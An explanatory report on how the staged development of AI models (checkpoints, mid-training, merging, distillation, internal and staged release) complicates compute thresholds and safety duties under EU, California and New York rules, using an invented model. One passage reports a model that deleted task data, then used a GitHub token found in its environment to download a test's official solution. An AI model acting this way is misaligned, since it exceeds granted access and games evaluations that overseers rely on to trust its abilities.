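# When a Partly Built or Staged AI System Should Trigger Safety Obligations

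## Why is it hard to say when an AI model is finished?

AI developers build large models in stages. A long first training run gives a model its general abilities, and further training fits it for particular work. The developer usually releases the model to its own staff first, then to a few chosen customers, and later to the public, with upgrades afterward. Governments and developers have attached safety obligations to this process. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft, or tell a regulator that it exists. Each obligation needs a trigger, meaning the event or measurement that brings it into force.

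It is hard to choose a trigger for safety obligations because an AI model has no completion date. Developers can run the model at almost any point in training. Its abilities change from stage to stage, sometimes a great deal after very little additional work, and people inside the company begin to rely on it well before any announcement.

### From the first training run to the upgrade

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which set how strongly each unit in a network influences the next. Training adjusts these numbers. In pre-training, the long first run, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm corrects the weights after each batch of predictions. This run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written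 by more than 100 independent experts. It gives the model most of its knowledge, including whatever the text held about pathogens or software flaws, and leaves the developer with a file of weights worth stealing.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run and test it like a finished model, though it may perform worse. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained in full on 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints scored lower on general tasks and mathematics, partly because a full run usually ends with a phase of smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which a mid-run checkpoint has not had.

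Few developers disclose what happens after pre-training, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models stage by stage, with 380 published checkpoints. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team then averaged the last few checkpoints, so the next stage began from weights that had not existed at any point in the run.

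That next stage, called "mid-training", continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including code, long documents and records of AI agents at work. It also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. In the broad sense, post-training covers all later training of the same model, including mid-training, but a developer could instead call mid-training the last part of pre-training, so where pre-training ends depends partly on naming.

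Post-training in the narrower sense mainly uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. The K2 Team made five copies of its large model and trained each with reinforcement learning in a different domain, such as web search or scientific reasoning. It then merged the five sets of weights into one model and fine-tuned the result. The reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together took 13.3 days. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical tasks at a computer's command line, the model solved 37.8% of tasks after mid-training, 46.1% after the merge and 70.2% at release.

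Part of that last jump came from better formatting. The merged model averaged 3.26 answers per attempt that the test software could not read, while the released model averaged 0.11. But the model's behavior also changed. After the merge, it still got stuck repeating futile interrupt commands in 11.6% of attempts, about as often as before, and fine-tuning brought this below 1%. An evaluator who stopped testing at the merged model would have missed this improvement, which came less than two weeks later.

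The merge itself took a few minutes. The merged model scored 68.1% on a test of difficult web research, compared with 62.5% for the copy trained for search. It also improved on Terminal-Bench, for which none of the five copies had been trained. The team reports no Terminal-Bench scores for the separate copies, so we don't know how much of that gain came from the merge. A developer can therefore get a more capable model with almost no further training.

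A model can also gain abilities from other developers' models. The examples in the final fine-tuning came mainly from two models by other companies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation, and it can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Developers can copy abilities from a closed model using only its answers, without access to its weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that development through distillation, merging and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) "makes it difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle".

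After training, a developer can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. The developer can add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model memory, a web browser or a command line and lets it work through a task in many steps. The developer can also use more computation for inference, when the trained model is run, so that it reasons longer before answering. Since January 2025, according to the same international report, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. Elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability in a test, has to account for both.

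Giving a model tools also adds risk. In one test recorded in *K2-Horizon*, the released model accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in its environment and used its network connection to download the task's official solution. The same weights could not have downloaded the solution without a network connection.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, commonly comes next. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says this period lasts weeks or months before a possible release. It also counts the use of an in-house version of a public model as internal use if that version has fewer safety filters or wider access. Staff use these models for engineering and AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the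 dangers as misuse, poor security and misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Outsiders see little of this, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal models lack the public scrutiny that pushes companies to fix released products.

The gap between internal and public models currently appears to be wide. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work. Anthropic has also begun to check models before internal use. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its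 published safety document for that model, includes a section on an alignment assessment before internal deployment.

Release often comes in steps as well. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a select group of cybersecurity defenders in late October 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). On 10 November, Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu announced that it was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). For about two weeks, people outside Google had access to the model before it was public. A staged release can also be permanent. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use with safeguards, and Mythos 5 is for trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

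General release exposes a model to everyone, including people trying to break its safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and others can remove the safeguards. After release, developers keep fine-tuning models and connecting them to new sources of information, so abilities build up over successive rounds without a new pre-training run. The version behind a published score can also change. Some of the headline results for the K2 Team's two mid-sized small models come from later checkpoints, made after an extra round of training to reduce repetitive loops.

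### Kinds of obligation and kinds of trigger

Safety rules ask developers for six main things:

- **Notify:** tell an authority that a model exists, is coming, or has caused a serious incident.
- **Test:** measure dangerous abilities and tendencies.
- **Secure:** protect the weights and the computers that hold them.
- **Mitigate:** reduce a risk, for instance by filtering requests or limiting who has access.
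- **Publish:** make the developer's safety policy or test results public.
- **Halt:** hold back a release, stop internal use or pause training until the risk is acceptable.

A single set of rules may require different safety steps at different times. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises one example, the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, developers carry out a full risk assessment before a release or significant update, do lighter testing and monitoring throughout, and release a model only once they judge every identified risk acceptable.

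Six kinds of trigger recur in laws and in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on testing for and responding to dangerous capabilities. Each trigger tends to miss a particular kind of case.

| Trigger | What brings the duty into force | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training passes a set number of operations | Gains from merging, tools and longer reasoning |
| Elapsed time | A set period has gone by since the last assessment | A jump in ability within the period |
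| Test result | The model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability | Abilities that weak elicitation failed to bring out |
| Internal use | Staff begin to work with the model | Theft of a checkpoint before anyone uses it |
| Release | People outside the company get access | Everything that happens before then |
| Modification | Someone changes the model or its safeguards | A series of small changes, each below the bar |

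Compute is the only one of the six that developers can estimate fairly well before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. This helps explain why several laws set thresholds in compute, and why some developers have decided when to test using "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods.

### How to count training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For a large dense language model, in which every token passes through every parameter, the European Commission gives a common approximation:

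C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes in a training step. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes about four. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

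Unlike dense models, many recent models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. For these, the number of parameters used per token is the better value of P. The K2 Team's largest model uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters per token, which puts its pre-training compute at roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give a figure 16 times as high.

Reinforcement learning requires a different compute calculation because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for each generated token, which is consistent with two for generating the token and six for training on it. Applying the 6PD formula to pre-training alone leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

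A developer can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The two methods should roughly agree, and a large gap suggests one of the inputs is wrong.

### An invented model

Real developers seldom publish all of these figures, so an invented model is useful for comparing one set of rules with another. Call it Larch. It is a dense language model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion), and its developer pre-trains it on 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion). Pre-training then takes

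6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The job would take about 56 days on 20,000 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Post-training adds 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP before the first release. Later, the developer trains the released model further and ships the result as an upgrade.

| Point in Larch's life | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
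|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 4.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| First release, after post-training | 3.0 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Upgrade | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.13 × 10^26 |

Post-training makes up 38% of Larch's compute at first release. That is a high share compared with the 17% that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found for reinforcement learning in one complete training pipeline, not counting earlier data generation. The paper predicts that the share will grow as models reason at greater length and take more steps per task. Larch's upgrade uses more compute than its first round of post-training, adding 45% to the total at release. All three versions have 400 billion parameters, so nobody could tell them apart by size.

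## What do the rules treat as "the model" being assessed?

Larch's pre-trained, released and upgraded versions have different weights and probably quite different abilities. Under the European Union's rules, all three count as one model, but a tester comparing scores would treat them as three. Someone worried about what customers can do with Larch would also ask about its filters and tools, which are not part of the weights. If a law requires a developer to assess "the model" before release, the meaning of that term determines whether last spring's assessment still covers what the developer sells today.

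### One pre-training run, one model

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and further duties on providers of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that Larch passes during pre-training. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks along the model's "entire lifecycle", a phrase from the Act's recitals.

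Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before it don't count as the beginning. Whatever the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later develops from the large run is still the same model, whether the work happens before or after the model goes on the market.

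The Commission identifies a model by what it was developed from, however much its abilities change. Under the guidelines, the K2 Team's five specialised copies, the merged model and the released version would all count as one model, even though the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 nearly doubled between mid-training and release.

Specialised versions also seem to fall under the rule. The Commission gives the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. It isn't a general-purpose model, because it can do little else. But if Larch's developer fine-tuned Larch for transcription, the resulting model would apparently count as another stage in Larch's lifecycle.

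It also matters who does the training. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by lawyers at Orrick, interprets the rule to mean that the original provider's later work is "never a new model". Only another company can create a new model by modifying an old one, and it does so if it uses more than a third of the original's compute. Larch's upgrade uses 45%, so an outside company that did the same training would become the provider of a new model, while Larch's own developer would still have the old one. This difference makes sense if the aim is to ensure that someone is responsible, because Larch's developer already is, while an outside company would not be unless the rules made it a provider.

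The broad definition affects both paperwork and testing. A provider must draw up technical documentation for each model it places on the market and keep that documentation current for the model's whole lifecycle. For a systemic-risk model, the provider must also assess and mitigate risks continuously. The Commission accepts a mix of ongoing measures and more thorough ones taken at regular intervals and before key decisions. A developer therefore can't leave an upgrade out of the assessment just because it came after launch. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

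If Larch's developer distils Larch into a small model trained from scratch, the Commission's rule doesn't clearly settle whether the small model is a new one. The small model inherits no weights from Larch and may have a large pre-training run of its own. The rule also sets no limit on how long a model can count as the same model. A developer that kept training the same base for three years would have one model throughout, even if the latest version could do things nobody had thought to test for at the start.

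### Versions in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. The chapter's glossary (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) also starts with a broad definition, in which "model" covers many versions, including the most advanced ones and those with few safeguards. When the chapter compares models, however, the word means a single version.

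An example shows the reason for the switch. Suppose Larch has a public version that filters questions about pathogens and an unfiltered version for the developer's own biologists. The sentence "Larch is no riskier than last year's model" could be true of the public version but false of the unfiltered one. If "model" meant the whole family on both sides of the comparison, the developer could choose whichever pair looked best. These comparisons affect how much money and time the developer spends, because the code requires less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

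Including the versions with few safeguards also matters because a thief or a malicious employee would probably prefer them to the public version. A developer that thinks mainly about its products could easily overlook these versions, since they may never be released.

California's law on frontier AI counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning together with that of the original training run. None of these rules specifies which file of weights to load for an individual test or what software to put around it.

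### What a company measures

Companies' own policies have to deal with that problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets its thresholds for "AI systems", and several depend on more than the weights. One threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. Anthropic calls the thresholds on its list "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends partly on usage, so the same weights could cross it on the day the company gave them more access.

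Another threshold, for automated research, can be reached in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Because the definition includes cost, cheaper inference could cause an unchanged model to meet the threshold.

The second way concerns the pace of AI progress rather than any single model. It requires progress to run, or look set to run, at double its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic would have to look at its research program as a whole to tell whether this requirement is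 met, because testing a checkpoint couldn't show it.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry add further things to assess. Anthropic wants developers to consider what attackers could do with stolen or modified weights, since a thief would not have to keep the company's filters. At the highest threshold, it also wants them to consider malicious insiders, whose tools may be less restricted than the public product. What an evaluator should test therefore depends on how the harm would come about. Judging the danger of theft requires the weights plus whatever tools a thief could add, while judging misuse by the public requires the product with its filters on.

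In practice, one assessment can cover several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers tests on several "snapshots", Anthropic's word for checkpoints, and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers need the helpful-only version because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could answer correctly. For the main human tests on biological and chemical weapons, participants generally used an early helpful-only snapshot with extended thinking, web search and research tools. The automated tests on novel biological weapons used the final version of Mythos 5.1.

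Removing the safeguards doesn't guarantee an accurate measure of ability. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic adds that some weaknesses the testers noticed, such as overoptimistic plans and guessed figures, may be more pronounced in that version than in the final one.

The card is also inconsistent about which version produced which result. Anthropic begins the section on catastrophic risks by saying that all the evaluations there ran on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only version. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive ones in others. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative, and there's no sign that these inconsistencies changed its conclusions, but they make it harder for outsiders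 to match scores to weights.

Knowing the weights wouldn't be enough, because scores also depend on the test setup. The card reports results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Anthropic had recently updated its software for this test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. With the updated software, Claude Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55. With the older software, Opus 5 had led by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic doesn't consider these small differences meaningful, but the change in setup reversed the ranking, which is a risk for any rule that compares one model's score with another's.

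Some tests measure people and software as well as the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on hard scientific problems. Anthropic attributed the teams' operational trouble partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use". With a better interface, the teams might have scored higher using the same weights.

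Anthropic also assesses all its models together. Its Risk Reports cover every model it has at the time, and the system card published with each release explains what the new model changes. The August 2026 report covers its models and actions as of 15 July. A clear benefit of this approach is that evidence from earlier incidents counts when a new model is assessed. In the September card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done in recent cybersecurity tests. Assessing models together is close to placing duties on the company as a whole.

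### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

The difference between these units becomes clear when a developer sells one set of weights under two names. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and again on 9 November 2026 with their 5.2 versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

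Separate model names don't always mean separate access. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Anthropic offers Claude Security to all Claude Enterprise customers, who can use the Mythos weights for this one purpose without passing the checks for direct access.

The safeguards affect ordinary performance too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) notes a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. The cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with unrelated tasks. Anthropic printed both scores in one table and explained the gap in a footnote.

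In July, users suspected that Anthropic had made the earlier Fable 5 worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found that the weights were the same and that a classifier (a program that screens requests) was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reported results that fit this account. Fable 5 scored close to Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger, and close to Opus 4.8 where they did.

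A customer who pays for Fable may therefore get answers from two different sets of weights. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests on the 5.1 pair, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An evaluator who tested only the stronger weights would have missed all of these attacks, while one who tested only Fable would underrate what a thief could do with the stolen weights. The arrangement can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card after changing one safeguard so that it hands requests to an Opus model.

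| Unit | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from one large pre-training run (the Commission's guidelines) | One model | One model only if both come from the same run |
| A single version (the Code of Practice, for comparisons) | Two, because the safeguards differ | Two |
| Bare weights | One | Two, if Anthropic retrained the model |
| The system a customer uses | Two, and Fable may include a fallback model | Two |

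The top right cell depends on whether Anthropic had done a new large pre-training run, which is the only thing that matters under the Commission's rule. A regulator can ask Anthropic, but outsiders would have to guess, because neither the product names nor Anthropic's descriptions settle it. In September, Anthropic called the 5.1 pair configurations of "a new large language model", and in November it wrote that it had "upgraded" Fable and Mythos.

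Under the European Commission's approach, Fable's safeguards clearly would not take it out of the systemic-risk class. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class despite passing the compute threshold, but the Commission will not accept the argument that existing or planned safeguards have removed the risk. Those safeguards count toward the provider's duty to reduce risk. This seems right for a pair like Fable and Mythos, because Fable's filters do nothing about the risk from Mythos users and would not help if someone stole the weights.

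### Broad and narrow units compared

The great advantage of a broad unit of assessment is that it leaves no gap between one model and the next. Larch's developer can't escape a duty by calling the checkpoint only a draft, or by calling the upgrade a separate product whose assessment hasn't started.

A broad unit makes it unclear what the evidence covers. "We assessed Larch" could be true even if the team tested a checkpoint from March without a web browser, while customers are using September's version with one. A developer may also be tempted to present a heavily retrained system as the same old model so that an old assessment appears to cover it. The Commission's demand for continuous assessment discourages this, but the guidelines leave providers a lot of room to judge which decisions are "key" and deserve a thorough new assessment.

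A narrow unit of assessment removes the vagueness but creates many more things to assess. Each of Larch's three versions could run with no safeguards, with the lighter safeguards for vetted customers, or with the full public set. Each could also run with or without tools, and with a small or large budget for reasoning. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Some tests take far too much work to repeat 36 times. One exercise for Mythos 5.1 needed five biologists with doctorates, a language-model expert to work with each of them, 16 hours to develop the plans, and independent experts to grade the results. Anthropic already allows itself to skip its most laborious tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier.

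Defining the assessed unit narrowly also lets a developer avoid a new assessment by keeping the defining feature constant and changing something else. If the duty applied to each new set of weights, Fable would need no assessment of its own once Mythos had one, despite the fallback model. If it applied to each product name, a developer could replace the weights behind an existing name without a new assessment.

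It seems better to use both units. The duty can apply to the whole family, so that it covers every stage, while developers label each test result with the checkpoint, safeguards, tools and reasoning budget used. Developers then wouldn't need to test every combination. For Larch, they could measure the ability of each of the three versions once, with no safeguards, the best tools and the large budget. They could then test the vetted and public safeguards on the two versions that customers receive. This comes to 3 + 4 = 7 assessments instead of 36.

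Testing only the least restricted version assumes that it is also the most dangerous, so that its results cover the other versions. Anthropic's experience gives two reasons for caution. Its helpful-only version sometimes refused requests anyway, and the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 went through another model, which a test of the main weights would not have included. If a product can pass a request to another model, the assessment needs to name that model too.

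## When does training compute trigger duties, and which compute counts?

A duty that covers a model's whole life still needs a starting point, and the European Union, California and New York all use training compute to set one. Larch's developer crosses the EU's threshold on the twelfth day of pre-training. It crosses California's more than halfway through the upgrade, when customers already have an earlier version. California's threshold is ten times higher, but the time between the two crossings also depends on which operations each set of rules counts, which only the EU has explained in much detail.

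### The EU's notice before training

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is the European Commission's rule of thumb for recognising a general-purpose model, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The main duties for providers of such models are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the higher threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

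Article 52 sets the timetable. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it "becomes known" that it will. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so they can know this before the model exists. The European Commission therefore expects providers to take these steps:

1. Before the large pre-training run starts, estimate the total training compute the model will use.
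2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, notify the Commission within two weeks.
3. If it is below, keep track of actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the line after all.

The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

Larch's developer plans to use 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP before the first release, so it knows from the start that it will have to notify. Larch crosses the threshold on day 12 of 56, after 4.2 trillion of its 20 trillion pre-training tokens. If the developer finished its estimate the evening before the run began, the two-week notification deadline would fall on day 14, two days after the crossing. But the rule also requires notification "without delay", which makes waiting the full two weeks hard to justify, and a company that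 has booked 20,000 chips for eight weeks probably knew much earlier. The rule does not specify when a plan becomes firm enough to count as knowledge.

The other duties start when the model crosses the threshold. Under the guidelines, a model is classed as systemic-risk as soon as it meets the condition, which Larch does on day 12. It is less clear how much the developer must do on that day, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

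A model can also cross the compute threshold after release. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^24 on an upgrade a year later. The total is then 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer would have to give notice under the instruction to keep counting throughout the model's life. One of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act is worded more narrowly. As given on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, it describes the total as including work meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". The word "including" leaves room for later training, but a provider could cite this passage to justify leaving out its upgrades.

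### Which operations count

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines also address particular cases.

| Use of compute | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
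| Training weights that the developer later merges or uses to start a new run | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as the reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
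| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Generating synthetic data, meaning text or other material a model produces for training, can add a lot to the compute total. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed the full set to select those ten.

Larch's size makes the effect easy to calculate, at about 2 operations per parameter to write a token and 6 to train on one. Suppose that Larch writes 10 trillion tokens and its developer trains it on the best 1 trillion:

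- Writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would pass the EU's threshold on its own, and the developer used nearly 70% of it to generate text that it then discarded. A developer that counted only updates to the weights would report less than a quarter of that total. The Commission uses this narrower count for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so a provider may need to keep two totals for the same model.

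Larch's developer could apparently take 8 × 10^24 FLOP off its total by posting all 10 trillion tokens online, because the exclusion of publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't depend on who generated the data. The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That makes sense for text that a developer collects from the web, but less sense for text it generated itself.

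Compute used to generate discarded samples counts, but compute used for failed experiments doesn't. The developer has to tell them apart by whether the work improved the model directly or only taught people something. If a developer tries a new way of generating data, finds that it doesn't work and throws out the results, it can leave out the compute. But if it keeps even a tenth of the results for training, it has to count the compute for the whole batch.

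The rule on reused weights stops a developer from resetting the count by calling the next stage of training a new run. It also covers merging, so the training of all five specialised copies that fed into the K2 Team's merged model would count. The guidelines don't specify whether the copies' shared pre-training counts once or five times. Counting it once is the sensible reading, since the team did that work only once.

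Distillation is treated much more leniently, because the compute that went into the teacher model doesn't count. Suppose Larch's developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, half of them written by Larch. The training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Larch uses another 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to write its half of the text, which counts if the text stays private. In that case, the small model's total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold. Including the 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP that went into Larch would bring the total to more than eight times the threshold.

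One practical argument for this exclusion is that a company distilling another firm's model usually can't find out how much compute went into it, though a developer distilling its own model has that figure. The exclusion matters if the small model counts as a new model or if another company does the distilling, but not if the small model counts as another stage of Larch, because Larch is already in the systemic-risk class.

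Providers must count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones does not lower the count. Their estimate of training compute must, in their best judgment, be accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions.

For Larch, an error of 30% makes no difference in the EU. If the estimate is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5.5 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26, which is still far above the threshold. The same error matters to a provider whose estimate is 8 × 10^24, because the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could hide a true figure over the threshold, which is a good reason to keep counting as training goes on.

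### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notice that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class even though it passes the compute threshold. The usual argument would be that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results or, if the model doesn't exist yet, forecasts of them. It also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's size, data, training methods and expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

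Filing these arguments doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they might after a big upgrade.

Over time, more providers should be able to win this argument. The Commission defines "the most advanced models" relative to the current leading models, so the standard rises as they improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. A model just above the threshold may have been close to the best in the world in 2023 and could be well behind in 2026. The law would still presume that it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider would have to prove otherwise.

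The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In its answers to common questions, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. For a small model distilled from Larch by another company, designation would probably be the only way into the class. But the Commission would have to notice the model first, and providers of models below the threshold have no duty to notify it.

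### The EU threshold in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the training compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July, still lists the threshold as 10^25 and marks no changes to the article.

Changing the threshold wouldn't need a new law. Article 51 requires the European Commission to adjust it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In May 2026, the Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

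Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the trade publication MLex, reported that the Commission would brief EU governments that September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by the following April, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

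The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Its press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), refers providers to the guidelines without mentioning a revision and names no systemic-risk models. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 52*. Such a list would show outsiders which developers have sent a notice and which models the Commission has let out of the class.

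### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes.

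Beyond that, California leaves most of the counting to the developer. The law has no rules on discarded synthetic data, merged weights or distillation, and it sets no margin of error. Larch's estimated compute at first release was 7.8 × 10^25 operations, 22% below the threshold of 10^26. If the true figure were 30% higher than the estimate, it would be 1.01 × 10^26, just above the threshold. Whether a developer this close crosses the threshold could also depend on whether it counts the compute used to generate text it later discarded.

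If the figures are right, Larch becomes a frontier model 63% of the way through the upgrade, when its total training compute reaches 10^26. Its developer may fall under the law sooner, because California defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. If Larch's developer planned the upgrade from the beginning, it was arguably a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training. If it decided on the upgrade only after launch, it became one when the upgrade began.

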